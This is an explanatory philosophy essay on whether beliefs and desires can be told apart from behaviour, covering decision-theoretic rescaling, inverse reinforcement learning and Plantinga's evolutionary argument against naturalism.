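# Whether beliefs and desires can be separated, and whether selection for behaviour favours true beliefs or useful ones

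## What are beliefs and desires, and what would it mean to separate them?

Everyday psychology and most philosophy of action explain what an agent does by citing two kinds of mental state, beliefs and desires. A belief represents how things are, and is false when the world does not match it. A desire sets a goal and moves the agent to bring it about. A man takes an umbrella because he believes it will rain and wants to stay dry. But a man who wanted to get wet, and who thought that umbrellas soak whoever stands under them, would take one too. So an act does not by itself reveal the belief behind it, which makes it difficult to know another mind. Evolution raises a related problem. Natural selection works on what organisms do, so it is not obvious why it should favour true beliefs over false ones that lead to the same acts. The philosopher Alvin Plantinga turned this worry into an argument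 against combining evolution with the denial of God.

### A rustle in the grass

An animal hears a rustle and can flee or stay. On such occasions, a predator is present with probability 0.05. A utility is a number for how strongly the animal wants an outcome, and is negative if the animal wants to avoid it. Fleeing has a utility of −1 whether or not a predator is there, because the animal loses some energy and some grazing. Staying has a utility of −50 if a predator is there and 0 if not.

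Decision theory, the formal study of choice, combines these numbers into an expected utility for each act. It multiplies the act's utility in each possible state of the world by the probability of that state, then adds the results.

- Fleeing: 0.05 × (−1) + 0.95 × (−1) = −1
- Staying: 0.05 × (−50) + 0.95 × 0 = −2.5

Fleeing is better, even though on 95 occasions out of 100 the animal will have run from nothing.

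The probability here is the belief, and the utilities are the desires. Neither determines the act alone. An animal that did not mind being eaten would stay at any probability, and an animal that minded very much would still do better to stay if the probability were below 0.02, because 50 times anything less than 0.02 is less than 1. Since the two are multiplied, a mistake in one can also make up for an oddity in the other. An animal that puts the probability at 0.5 and the harm at only −5 also gets −2.5 for staying, so it also runs, although its belief is ten times too high and its dread ten times too weak. This is an offsetting pair, a false belief and an unusual desire that together produce the same behaviour as a true belief and an ordinary desire.

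The belief here comes in degrees, which changes what makes it mistaken. An outright belief that a predator is present is false whenever there is none. A degree of belief of 0.05 is mistaken if noticeably more or fewer than one in twenty rustles of this sort come with a predator.

### Which way the fit runs

Philosophers usually distinguish a belief, such as the 0.05, from a desire, such as the −50, by its direction of fit. The idea goes back to Elizabeth Anscombe, who in 1957 imagined a man shopping with a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists may end up identical, but if the shopper has butter on his list and comes home with margarine, the mistake is in what he did, whereas if the detective's list doesn't match the basket, the mistake is in the list. Thompson (1998), in *Intention*, explains the contrast by how each man would correct the mismatch: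 the detective would change his list, and the shopper would change what is in the basket. A belief should fit the world and is true or false, while a desire is a demand that the world fit it and is, in the terms of the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes*, satisfied or unsatisfied. If predators turn out to be rarer than the animal supposed, its estimate needs correcting, but if a predator does appear, the animal's wish that it had not is not mistaken.

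Turning the metaphor into a definition has proved harder. The philosopher Michael Smith proposed that a belief that p tends to go out of existence when its owner has a perception with the content that not-p, while a desire that p tends to endure and to dispose its owner to bring p about. Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, reply that an experienced driver who seems to see puddles on a hot, dry road has no tendency to stop believing that the road is dry. One can repair Smith's definition by adding that the driver must take the perception to be accurate, but taking it to be accurate is itself a belief, so the definition becomes circular. Smith's account of desire also faces a counterexample. A fair-weather fan wants her team to win only until it starts losing, so her desire gives way to the facts as a belief is supposed to.

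These objections count against using direction of fit to reduce belief and desire to something more basic, but much less against using it to describe them. Sobel and Copp themselves accept that beliefs and desires are subject to different standards, which is enough for most of what follows.

Robert Stalnaker, in *Inquiry* (1984), defined belief and desire in terms of each other, as "correlative dispositional states". Stanley gives both definitions in *“Assertion” and Intentionality*. An agent desires that p if it is disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring p about in a world where its beliefs, whatever they are, were true. It believes that p if it is disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy its desires, whatever they are, in a world where p and its other beliefs were true.

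Each definition mentions the other state. The animal's running is evidence that it believes a predator may be near, provided that it wants not to be eaten, and evidence that it wants not to be eaten, provided that it believes a predator may be near and that running helps. So nobody can work out one state first and then infer the other from it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) conclude in *AI Wellbeing* that anyone who defines belief and desire by dispositions has to examine the agent's dispositions together, and ask whether they are those of a being that acts on its beliefs to satisfy its desires.

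The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) considers whether desire can be defined without mentioning belief. If desiring p were just a disposition to act so as to bring p about, then a woman who tends to stutter would desire to stutter. The definition can exclude this case by requiring that she be disposed to do whatever she *believes* is likely to bring p about. But a nervous tennis player who believes that serving in a certain way will cause a double fault may serve that way because of this belief, even though she does not want to double-fault. Ruth Millikan and David Papineau avoid this problem by defining a desire as a state whose biological function is to produce actions that satisfy it. The player's belief does not count as a desire on this definition, because causing double faults is not part of its function.

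Stalnaker also held that a belief that p is a state which, under optimal conditions, arises in its owner only if p is true, and because p is true (or because of some other fact that entails p). Tree rings indicate a tree's age in much the same way. This condition ties belief to the world without relying on desire, since an animal's alarm is about predators partly because predators cause it under optimal conditions. The account therefore depends heavily on which conditions count as optimal. If wind causes most of the alarms, a defender of the account has to explain why conditions are defective on those occasions, and can't do so by appealing to how often they occur.

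### What separation could mean

Whether belief and desire are separable depends on what one is asking, and there are at least three different things to ask.

One question is whether beliefs and desires are distinct in nature, so that having one is never just a way of having the other. Hume thought that they are, and argued for this in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise* of 1739–40. He calls a passion an "original existence" which copies nothing. When he is angry, he writes, he no more refers to some other object than when he is thirsty, or sick, or more than five feet tall. We use reason to discover what causes what, and this directs the impulse to act, but the impulse comes from the prospect of pleasure or pain. A desire can still depend on a belief. In Hume's example, a man longs for a fruit because he supposes that it tastes excellent, and the longing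 stops once he is convinced that he is wrong.

Some philosophers deny that beliefs and desires are distinct. On one old view, to desire something is to believe it good, which would make desire a kind of belief. David Lewis argued that this view leads to inconsistency for a rational agent as decision theory describes one, because beliefs and desires change by different rules when new evidence comes in. Others have restated the view to try to avoid his objection. Rats are perhaps a more telling counterexample for an inquiry into evolution. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that rats seem to want to get away from cats but do not seem to represent anything as good.

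A different question is whether an observer could work out what an animal believes and wants if she knew everything it does and everything it would do in other circumstances. Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, whose view is called interpretationism, held that to have beliefs and desires is for one's behaviour to make sense as rational in the light of them. An animal can meet that condition even if the observer cannot decide between 0.05 with −50 and 0.5 with −5.

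Finally, beliefs and desires might be separable in the sense that the mechanisms producing one can change without changing the other. If a mutation sharpened the animal's hearing, its estimate of the danger would change, but its dislike of being eaten would presumably stay the same. If a single mechanism fixed both, no such change would be possible. This sense may matter most for evolution, since selection can improve beliefs without changing desires only if some inherited differences affect beliefs alone.

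A system can pass one of these tests and fail another. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss language agents, programs that combine a text-generating neural network with files of memories, goals and plans. In a simulated town built by Park and colleagues in 2023, one such agent had the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party written into its description, and it invited its neighbours. Its observations and its goal were stored as separate sentences, so a programmer could delete the goal without changing the observations. A simple program that learns by trial and error from numerical rewards could also have beliefs on Stalnaker's definitions, provided that it responds to changes around it in ways that promote its goal. Yet it might contain only a learned link from rustle to flight, with no part that holds the estimate or the dislike. Conversely, an animal might compute its estimate, 0.05, and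 its dislike, −50, in independent circuits, yet flee from the rustle exactly as an animal with 0.5 and −5 would.

Some states also can't be classified as beliefs or desires from their make-up alone. The essay *Direction of Fit* describes a robot that updates its prior expectation as it shakes hands with people. A single parameter controls the size of the update. When the parameter is high, the robot adjusts its expectation to the other person's hand, and the handshake is limp. When the parameter is low, the robot keeps its expectation fixed and forces the hand to match. The same expectation functions as a belief at the high setting and as a desire at the low one. Some writers think that certain states in animals function as both at once.

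### True, reliable and useful

Selection acts on behaviour. A predator catches the animal that stays after a rustle, whatever the animal took the rustle to be. Two animals that flee on the same occasions, and lose the same time and energy by fleeing, will on average leave the same number of descendants, even if their internal estimates and aversions differ. A belief therefore affects fitness, which is expected success in leaving descendants, through the movements it helps to cause. (Brains use energy, so selection may also favour whichever of two ways of producing the same movements uses less, but that has nothing to do with truth either.) Animals mostly inherit belief-forming mechanisms rather than particular beliefs. These mechanisms are processes such as hearing, memory and inference that take in evidence and yield beliefs. Two animals that respond alike to a rustle may respond differently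 to a shadow or a smell, and selection acts on all the behaviour that a mechanism produces over thousands of occasions.

We therefore have to distinguish three kinds of success. A belief is true if things are as it represents them. A mechanism is reliable if most of the beliefs it produces are true in the conditions where the animal uses it. A belief is useful if it leads to behaviour that serves the animal's fitness. Suppose that −1 and −50 measure the outcomes' effects on fitness as well as how much the animal minds them, although nothing guarantees this. Suppose also that some animals hear 100 rustles, five of which come from predators.

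An animal that always takes the rustle for a predator has 95 false beliefs and five true ones. It flees every time and loses 100 in total. An animal that always takes the rustle for wind is right 95 times, so its mechanism counts as reliable. But it always stays, and loses 250 to the five predators, assuming it survives long enough to meet them all. The more reliable mechanism therefore leaves the animal worse off. Still, the example doesn't support the idea that false beliefs are good for animals. An animal that could hear the difference between predators and wind would flee five times and lose only 5. One that couldn't, but accurately estimated the chance of a predator at 0.05, would flee every time and lose 100, the same as the first animal, without believing anything false.

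The alarmist loses 1 with each false alarm and gains nothing from it, but benefits overall from the habit of raising the alarm. In *The Evolution of Misbelief*, McKay and Dennett draw the same distinction when they argue that some misbeliefs, namely certain positive illusions, are themselves adaptive, not just the systems that produce them.

The philosopher Richard Feldman objects to what he calls a tempting argument, which leaves out these distinctions. The argument is that true beliefs help survival more than false ones do, so reliable ways of forming beliefs help more than unreliable ones. Since reliable ways are rational and we evolved, we must therefore use rational ways. Feldman replies that selection need not favour only, or even mainly, reliable strategies, and that a strategy's being advantageous does not show that we have it. The example of the animal that heard only wind supports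 his first objection. Nanay takes an intermediate position, that correct representation brings an advantage when it directly guides what the organism does, but not everywhere.

A belief's usefulness, unlike its truth, also depends on what the animal desires. Suppose the animal that always hears wind has an unusual dread of wind, strong enough to make it run. It now flees from all 100 rustles, with the same total loss of 100 as the alarmist. Its belief is true 95 times, and each time the running is wasted. The other five times its belief is false, and the false belief and the unusual desire together save its life.

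## Can behaviour alone show what a system believes and what it wants?

Gilbert Ryle argued in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) that to believe something is to be disposed to behave in certain ways. He gave the example of a gardener who expects rain and so leaves the watering can in the toolshed, keeps his coat handy and plants out more seedlings. If Ryle was right, someone who watched the gardener for long enough could infer his belief from what he does. Peter Geach and Roderick Chisholm both objected in 1957 that an observer can do this only if she already knows what the gardener wants.

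Ryle described how a gardener who expects rain behaves, but Geach noticed that he had tacitly assumed the gardener wants the garden to do well. A corrupt servant who wanted it ruined might expect rain just as firmly and do none of the things Ryle described. Geach also cites Dr Johnson, who did penance in the market-place at Uttoxeter. Suppose Johnson first stood about bareheaded, waiting for a threatened shower to fall. He expected rain, but nobody could tell this from his behaviour without knowing that he wished to do penance.

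In *Perceiving*, Chisholm argues that defining an expectation by a bodily state fails unless the definition also mentions other beliefs or desires. In his example, Jones expects to meet his aunt at the railway station within 25 minutes. This could be defined as Jones being in a bodily state that meeting her would satisfy and missing her would upset. The definition fails if Jones meets his aunt but takes her for someone else, if he thinks the station is the bus terminal and so is surprised to meet her there, or if by then he wants something else so much that he hardly cares.

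Chisholm also criticised R. B. Braithwaite's proposal that a man believes p if he acts in ways that tend to satisfy his desires if p is true, but not if p is false. He pointed out that some people have correctly believed that the water below Niagara Falls is deep and have wanted to survive a trip over the falls, yet have gone over in a way that was unlikely to keep them alive. Stalnaker's later definition avoids this problem because the actions need only tend to satisfy the agent's desires if p and the agent's other beliefs, such as that the barrel will hold, are all true.

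Desires are no easier to infer from behaviour. As Block points out in *Troubles with Functionalism*, an agent may not know what would lead to its goal.

The philosopher U. T. Place thought that Ryle's view could withstand these objections. By Ohm's law, the current through a wire depends on both the voltage across it and its resistance, so neither alone is enough to predict the current. Beliefs and desires could likewise be dispositions that produce behaviour only in combination. This seems a fair defence of the idea that they are dispositions, but it doesn't help an observer infer them from behaviour. Someone who could measure only current could not distinguish a wire from another with twice the resistance and twice the voltage across it. An electrician can measure the voltage separately with a voltmeter, but it is not obvious what the equivalent would be for a mind.

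### Rescaling

The expected utility of an act a is the sum of P(s) × U(a,s) over all states of the world s, where P(s) is the probability the agent gives to s and U(a,s) is the utility of doing a in s. So if we divide the probability of a state by some factor and multiply the utility of every act in that state by the same factor, the agent's choices stay the same. The factor can differ from state to state, provided the new probabilities still add up to 1.

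An accurate animal hears a rustle, puts the chance of a predator at 0.05 and flees. A complacent animal puts the chance at 0.005, but its utilities are ten times as large as the accurate animal's if a predator is there, and 0.955 times as large (0.95/0.995) if none is.

| | Chance of a predator | Fleeing: predator / no predator | Staying: predator / no predator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate animal | 0.05 | −1 / −1 | −50 / 0 |
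| Complacent animal | 0.005 | −10 / −0.955 | −500 / 0 |

For the complacent animal:

- Fleeing: 0.005 × (−10) + 0.995 × (−0.955) = −1
- Staying: 0.005 × (−500) + 0.995 × 0 = −2.5

These are the accurate animal's figures, so it flees too.

The offsetting pair with a probability of 0.5 and a harm of −5 also gives these figures, but it is much easier to detect. Suppose the animals can also graze at the mouth of a burrow, where they lose 1 by bolting if a predator is there and nothing otherwise, or move to a safe but poorer patch, where they lose 0.3 whatever happens. The accurate animal values the burrow at 0.05 × (−1) = −0.05 and grazes there. The animal with 0.5 values it at −0.5 and moves to the poorer patch. The complacent animal values the burrow at 0.005 × (−10) = −0.05 and the patch at −0.3, because its dislike of poor grazing also depends on whether a predator is present. It therefore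 grazes at the burrow, as the accurate animal does, and the two would make the same choices however many options we added.

### Savage and the constant prize

This seems to conflict with a theorem Leonard Savage proved in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). If an agent's preferences among acts obey certain postulates, exactly one probability function represents them, together with a utility function that is unique apart from its zero and its unit. Many people have taken this to mean that choices reveal beliefs.

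Savage's theorem gives a single probability because it assumes that a consequence has the same utility in every state. Offering someone a choice between $100 if it rains and $100 if it snows shows which she thinks more likely only if the money is worth as much to her in the rain as in the snow. Robert Aumann raised this problem in a 1971 letter to Savage. A man whose wife faces a dangerous operation might prefer to bet $100 on her survival than on a coin toss, even if he thinks her chances are no better than even, because the money would mean little to him if she died. An observer who ignored this would wrongly conclude that he thought she was more likely to live than die.

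Savage's postulates exclude some state-dependent utilities. An animal would violate them if, purely as a matter of taste, it preferred running to resting when a predator was near and resting to running otherwise. But the postulates can't exclude a dependence that multiplies all the utilities in a state by the same positive number. The complacent animal makes the same choices as the accurate one, so it obeys the postulates if the accurate one does. Savage's method would then attribute to it a probability of 0.05, although its actual estimate is 0.005.

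According to *State Dependent Expected Utility for Savage's State Space* (Wakker and Zank, 1999), allowing state-dependence in general requires giving up the postulate that an agent's preference for betting on one event over another is independent of the prize.

So the uniqueness depends on what the theorist treats as constant. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2016), in *State-dependent utilities*, show that two representations can be equivalent although they treat different acts as constant. For the accurate animal, a run of a given length is the same loss whether or not a predator is there, whereas for the complacent animal, the same loss would be a short run if a predator is there and a much longer one if not. Both ways of measuring loss are consistent, and the animals' choices are not evidence for one over the other.

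Schervish and his co-authors also prove that one can recover a unique state-dependent utility by using a new kind of hypothetical act, in which an auxiliary experiment settles both the prize and the state. In the animals' case, this would be a lottery with known odds that decided both whether a predator was there and whether the animal ran. The accurate animal would not mind whether a predator was there when it ran, whereas the complacent animal would strongly prefer to run with no predator there. But nobody can offer an ordinary agent this choice. One can ask people what they would prefer, but then the evidence is no longer only their choices. Karni and Schmeidler, in *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, accept that the probabilities are not unique and give an economic reason for selecting one of them.

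The two animals might differ only in notation, as a temperature in Celsius differs from the same temperature in Fahrenheit. *Realism and representations in decision theory* defends the opposite view, that representations which determine the same preferences may still not be psychologically equivalent. Predators cause one rustle in twenty, so an animal that really puts the chance at one in two hundred is mistaken. But if the animals differ only in notation, there is no fact about whether that animal is mistaken, and it would make little sense to ask whether selection favours true beliefs in animals like these.

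### Mixing probability with desirability

Richard Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* (1965) does without constant consequences. Jeffrey gave a probability and a desirability to the same things, namely propositions, including propositions about what the agent does. The desirability of a proposition is the average desirability of the various ways in which it could be true, weighted by how probable each would be if it were true. But this theory doesn't yield a unique probability either, as the mathematician Ethan Bolker showed. If P and D represent an agent's preferences, so do

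P′(X) = P(X) × (c·D(X) + d)

D′(X) = (a·D(X) + b) ÷ (c·D(X) + d)

for any numbers a, b, c and d such that ad − bc is positive, c·D(X) + d is positive for every X that could be true, and c·D + d equals 1 for a proposition that is certain.

Suppose the accurate animal is cornered and can only wait. A predator has probability 0.05 and desirability −50, its absence has probability 0.95 and desirability 0, and the overall prospect is worth −2.5. With a = 1, b = 0, c = 0.01 and d = 1.025, the animal thinks a predator about half as likely (probability about 0.026) and dreads it almost twice as much (desirability about −95), but the overall prospect is still worth −2.5.

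Jeffrey's agents have less freedom than the rescaled ones, because the factor for each proposition depends on how desirable it is. If c is positive, good things become more probable and bad things less so, as they might for an optimist with compensating wants. If there is no limit to how good or how bad things can be, c must be 0, since otherwise some probability would be negative. In that case the probabilities are unique.

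### Is the division an accident?

*Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?* (Wei Dai, 2009), a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses Vladimir Nesov's related observation that preferences representable by a probability function and a utility function can also be represented by two probability functions. The first is the original probability function. The second comes from multiplying each proposition's probability by its desirability, on a scale where every desirability is positive, and rescaling the results to add up to 1. The agent prefers whichever proposition has the higher ratio of the second function to the first. One can also blend the two functions until neither looks especially like belief, and Jeffrey's P′ is such a blend.

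Wei Dai therefore asked whether the division between beliefs and values might be an accident of human evolution rather than something all rational minds share. He did not claim this was likely, only that nobody understood the matter well enough to rule it out. He asked because people tend to think that beliefs can be wrong in a way that values can't, and because Eliezer Yudkowsky had proposed that an AI should act on what humanity would want if people's false beliefs were corrected. That proposal requires separating beliefs from values.

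He also asked why human preferences have a structure that lets anyone factor them. The products exist only if what an agent prefers in one possible world doesn't depend on what happens in the others, an assumption decision theorists call independence. For example, if I prefer to get an apple rather than an orange when a coin lands heads, I should have that preference whichever fruit I would get on tails. Some commenters doubted that human preferences meet this condition.

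Others explained the division by convenience. A mind with two probability functions would have to revise both whenever evidence came in, but a mind with a probability function and a utility function has to revise only the probabilities. One commenter added that beliefs free of values can serve as building blocks for any kind of inference or planning, and that a sea slug or a robot vacuum cleaner lacks the division because it would gain too little from the extra complexity. These seem to me the most promising answers, although they are conjectures about design that nobody in the discussion tested on a brain. Another suggestion was that people who start from the same prior probabilities and differ only in their utilities can tell each other their conclusions without sharing all their evidence. That might help explain the division in creatures that talk and trust one another, but it does not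 explain it in rats.

An exchange about a dog shows how hard it is to separate beliefs from desires. The dog barks, someone pokes it with a hot poker, and it then barks less. One commenter said the dog had come to value barking less. Another replied that it still valued freedom from pain and had only learned that barking leads to the poker. The first then suggested that only the strength of some connections between neurons had changed, and that this does not distinguish between the two descriptions. The drop in barking is consistent with all three views.

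### Agents who are not rational

Unlike the agent considered so far, real people don't always maximise expected utility, which makes the observer's problem much worse. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, studied this problem in inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of computer science in which a program tries to work out what someone wants from what she does. They model a person as a reward function, which gives a number to each act in each situation, and a planner, which turns any reward function into a policy (a rule for what to do in every situation). The planner contains all her rationality and biases, and presumably her false beliefs too. The observer knows the policy perfectly and has to find the reward function and planner that produced it.

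Without further assumptions, behaviour alone cannot show what a system believes and wants. For any policy and reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function, even if it is only a planner that ignores its input and always outputs that policy. For example, an animal that runs from rustling sounds might dislike being eaten and plan well. It might instead want to be eaten but always choose the action that serves its wants worst. It might want nothing and simply run, or it might want to do exactly what it does in each situation.

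Preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out the last three pairs, even though they seem silly. Armstrong and Mindermann measured the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and proved that the silly pairs are among the simplest that fit the behaviour. Any pair that fits the behaviour contains enough information to compute the policy, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest description of the policy. A few extra lines of code turn that description into a planner that always outputs the policy, or into a reward of 1 for obeying it. Reversing both a person's wants and her planner adds only two minus signs, so a preference for simplicity does not even distinguish what she wants from its exact opposite.

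The proofs assume a programming language in which such operations are short, but other languages could make them long. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the pair we would find reasonable is considerably more complex than the silly ones. They argue that a reasonable pair must specify, for instance, exactly how much irrelevant numbers sway what people will pay for chocolate and for wine. I find this plausible, but even if the conjecture is false, the reasonable pair is at most slightly simpler than the silly ones.

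People often agree about what someone wants. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we must share assumptions, not learned from observation, about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. Donald Davidson's principle of charity, which tells an interpreter to assume that people are mostly right and reasonable, is one such assumption.

### What other evidence could help

Watching the agent in more varied situations exposed the animal whose probability was 0.5, but it cannot expose the complacent one. Nor would it help Armstrong and Mindermann's observer, who already knows what the agent would do in every situation. It would help to know the strength of one of the agent's goals from some other source. An experimenter could try rewarding animals with food, but a frightened animal may have little appetite. A pellet would then be worth less to it when a predator is near,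 making the utility state-dependent again. The prospects are better with an artificial system whose designer sets its goals. Under certain conditions, an observer can then recover the system's world model from its behaviour across many goals.

Suppose instead that we could ask the animals how likely it is that a predator is there, and that we fined them in proportion to the square of their error. The accurate animal minimises its expected fine by reporting 0.05. So does the complacent animal, even though it believes 0.005, because the fine matters ten times as much to it if a predator is there. A report made for payment is another act, so the rescaling applies to it too. The complacent animal would report 0.005 only if it wanted to say what it believed regardless of the payment. We can often safely assume this of people, much more safely than we can assume that money means the same to them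 in every circumstance, but it is still an assumption about a desire.

We also have to know what the words mean. Chisholm imagines a German speaker, Karl, who sees a fox and says yes to the question "Hund?" Karl may have mistaken the fox for a dog, or he may use "Hund" for foxes too, and we can't tell which without knowing what he believes about the animal. People are also not always right about themselves. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people describe their own values differently depending on the order of the questions, and that they overlook some of their own biases.

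The remaining option is to examine the system's internal workings. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player, Alice, who holds a very strong hand against Bob, though Bob has been betting as if his were stronger. She calls. Perhaps she wants his money and thinks she will win, or perhaps she wants Bob himself, hopes to flatter him by losing, and thinks he will win. Her call fits both explanations, but we could tell them apart if we could read the program she runs. If it estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when that chance is above one half, she is after money. If it instead estimates the chance from Bob's manner and calls when it is below one half, she is after Bob.

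This is the best evidence of the three, because it can distinguish agents that behave identically. But we still need to know that the variable labelled as the chance of winning stands for that, and brains have no labels. A researcher might find cells whose activity follows the proportion of rustles that come from predators and doesn't change with hunger, and she could reasonably infer that they carry the animal's estimate of that proportion. To tell whether a given level of activity means 0.05 or 0.005, she could compare it with the cells' response to other events whose frequency she knows, but she would have to assume that the animal estimates those frequencies correctly.

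## How does Plantinga pair false beliefs with unusual desires?

Alvin Plantinga argues that natural selection need not favour true beliefs, because an unusual desire can offset a false belief's effect on behaviour. He set out the argument in *Warrant and Proper Function* (1993) and has revised it several times since.

Plantinga's argument in *Evolution versus Naturalism* uses three propositions. R is the claim that our cognitive faculties, the mechanisms that form our beliefs, are reliable. N is naturalism, the view that there is no such person as God or anything like God. E is the claim that we and our faculties evolved in the way contemporary evolutionary theory describes. Plantinga holds that P(R|N&E), the probability of R given N and E, is either low or "inscrutable", meaning that we cannot tell what it is. He does not object to E alone, since he thinks God could have guided evolution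 towards reliable faculties. He asks about an imagined species, much like us, that evolved without guidance on a planet like Earth, so that our confidence in ourselves doesn't sway the estimate.

The answer depends on how these creatures' beliefs are related to their behaviour. Fitelson and Sober (1998), in *Plantinga's Probability Arguments Against Evolutionary Naturalism*, list the five possibilities in the 1993 book:

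1. Beliefs have no causal connection with behaviour.
2. Beliefs do not cause behaviour, but are effects of it or of events that also cause it.
3. Beliefs cause behaviour through their syntax (roughly, their physical form in the brain), and what they represent makes no difference.
4. What beliefs represent does affect behaviour, but in ways that harm the creature's fitness.
5. What beliefs represent affects behaviour in ways that help its fitness.

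Plantinga thinks that in the first four cases, reliable faculties would be improbable or their probability inscrutable. In the first three, a belief's truth has no effect on the creature's behaviour. Fitelson and Sober accept his verdict only for the first. They object to his treatment of the second, pointing out that a single gene can cause both anaemia and resistance to malaria, so the two occur together in some populations although neither causes the other. Beliefs and behaviour with a common cause might also occur together. Plantinga brings in desire when he discusses the fifth possibility, the common-sense view.

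### Paul and the tiger

In *An Evolutionary Argument Against Naturalism*, a lecture outline, Plantinga imagines Paul, a prehistoric hominid who runs from an approaching hungry tiger. The obvious explanation is that Paul believes the tiger will eat him if he stays, and doesn't want it to, but Plantinga gives five others.

| What Paul falsely believes | What Paul wants |
|---|---|
| This tiger is unlikely to eat him | A tiger to eat him, so he goes to look for a better prospect |
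| The tiger is a big friendly cat, and running away is the best way to pet it | To pet it |
| Running away from the tiger is running towards it | Presumably, to reach the tiger |
| The tiger is an illusion that he sees regularly | To keep his weight down, so he has resolved to run a mile each time he sees it |
| The tiger's appearance is the starting signal for a 1600-metre race | To win the race |

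The first variant shows most clearly how a false belief and an unusual desire can offset each other, since either alone would endanger Paul but together they save him. If he had the same desire but saw the danger, he would stay and die. If he had the same belief but an ordinary wish to live, he would have little reason to run.

Most of the other desires are common ones, such as wanting to pet a cat, lose weight or win a race. In these variants, Paul is so wrong about his situation that an ordinary desire, though not the one we would expect, happens to give him a reason to run. When he wants to pet the cat, he also needs a second false belief, about how to pet one.

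These explanations fit one act, but many of them would fail on another occasion. If the tiger appeared while Paul was up a tree, a man who feared tigers would stay there, but the racer would climb down and run. Plantinga acknowledges that it is easy to find many belief-desire combinations for a single action, and harder to see how most of Paul's beliefs could be false while his behaviour stayed adaptive.

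The philosopher Evan Fales argued that false beliefs become dangerous once a creature reasons with them. *A Defense of Naturalistic Naturalized Epistemology* (Lemos, 2003) quotes his story of Freddy, who is carrying a heavy rock he believes is light and soft. Freddy nearly steps on a puff adder. He believes that light, soft things kill adders, so he drops the rock on it and survives. When he then meets an angry warthog, he climbs onto the rock and dances in its path, because he also believes that dancing on something light deters warthogs.

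Freddy's mistake about the rock was harmless only because he also made a particular mistake about snakes. Valid reasoning from true premises leads to true conclusions on any subject, but false premises can lead to anything, so Freddy would need a new lucky error for each new inference. Stephen Law has made a related argument about belief-forming mechanisms.

### The tribe that believes in witches

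Plantinga's solution is to make the errors systematic. In *An Evolutionary Argument Against Naturalism*, an extract from his book *Warranted Christian Belief*, Plantinga (2000) imagines a tribe whose members think that everything is a witch or a demon. They believe that one witch is good to eat, or that a certain demon will probably eat them if they give it a chance. Witches and demons don't exist, so nearly all their beliefs are false, but they eat the right things and run from the right things.

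In a reply to Fales that Lemos quotes, Plantinga explains why such beliefs would be false. In this version, the tribe believes that God created everything, and its members can refer to a thing only by calling it a creature of some kind. If there is no God, as naturalists think, then nothing is a creature in the tribe's sense. On Bertrand Russell's analysis of descriptions, "the tiger creature approaching me is dangerous" means that exactly one tiger creature is approaching and that it is dangerous. The belief is therefore false, even if a dangerous tiger is approaching.

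Unlike Paul, the members of the tribe want food and safety and act for ordinary reasons. A tribesman who hears a rustle may put the chance of a tiger-witch at 0.05 and dread tiger-witches exactly as much as other people dread tigers. The false part of the belief is the same for every object, so it never favours one act over another, and no odd desire has to make up for it. It also carries through inference without leading to the wrong act. From "tiger-witches are dangerous" and "this is a tiger-witch", the tribesman concludes that this witch is dangerous, and he is right to run.

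The tribe example therefore answers Fales, but it drops the unusual desires. The tribe also seems to be right about everything that matters for survival. Plantinga considers the objection that its beliefs are loosely accurate, and replies that one could construct a stranger tribe whose members ascribe witches to things instead of properties. Anything that has one particular witch is what we would call red. These beliefs would not be even loosely accurate. But the members would still have a state that occurs in response to red things, and one can doubt whether that state is really about a witch. This doubt raises the question of whether content can be separated from behaviour.

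Lemos doubts that our ancestors resembled either tribe. He suggests that early humans or their forebears had beliefs more like "that's dangerous" or "that's food". Calling something "that" implies no view about who created it, and the idea of a creature of God requires fairly sophisticated thought. Lemos is speculating about minds nobody can examine, but his objection is the right kind because it concerns what probably evolved, whereas the tribes show only what could exist.

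### Possible, numerous and probable

Plantinga's examples show that false beliefs, paired with certain desires, can lead to adaptive behaviour. The ease with which he produces them suggests that very many such pairs are possible. Neither point establishes how likely natural selection is to produce these pairs, and P(R|N&E) depends on that likelihood.

Plantinga writes that his question is really about "the proportion of true beliefs among adaptive beliefs", and that for every true adaptive belief one can easily think of a false one that would be adaptive in the same circumstances. But the beliefs one can think of need not be the beliefs that evolve. Suppose each true belief system has 1,000 false alternatives that produce equally good behaviour. If each false system arises by mutation as often as the true one, the true one has about one chance in 1,000 of being the system that evolves. If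 each arises a ten-thousandth as often, the false ones together arise a tenth as often as the true one, and the true one's chance is about 91 per cent.

So the argument works only if the false systems are probable as well as numerous. According to Lemos, Plantinga eventually conceded that three of his five scenarios were problematic, but insisted that the other two, control of behaviour by syntax and adaptive false belief, were each as probable as the scenario in which our faculties are reliable. The example of Paul and the witches illustrates adaptive false belief but gives no reason to think it equally probable.

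Fitelson and Sober make this objection in biological terms. Zebras do not fire machine guns at lions, though doing so might well work better than running away. No ancestral zebra had the trait, so selection could not favour it. Selection acts only on the variants that occur in a population, but Plantinga argues as if it acted on every variant we can conceive. He could reply that systems of adaptive false beliefs did occur among our ancestors, but Fitelson and Sober see no reason to think that anyone could defend this claim. Their objection shows that listing more combinations of beliefs and desires cannot settle the matter, but it doesn't prove that reliable faculties were likely, since they do not show that the false systems were absent.

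Plantinga's one real example is religious belief. He points out that it is nearly universal and that naturalists consider it false but adaptive. If they are right on both counts, some adaptive false beliefs were certainly available to selection. But this is evidence only about religion, and people with very different religions still agree about practical matters such as which animals are dangerous.

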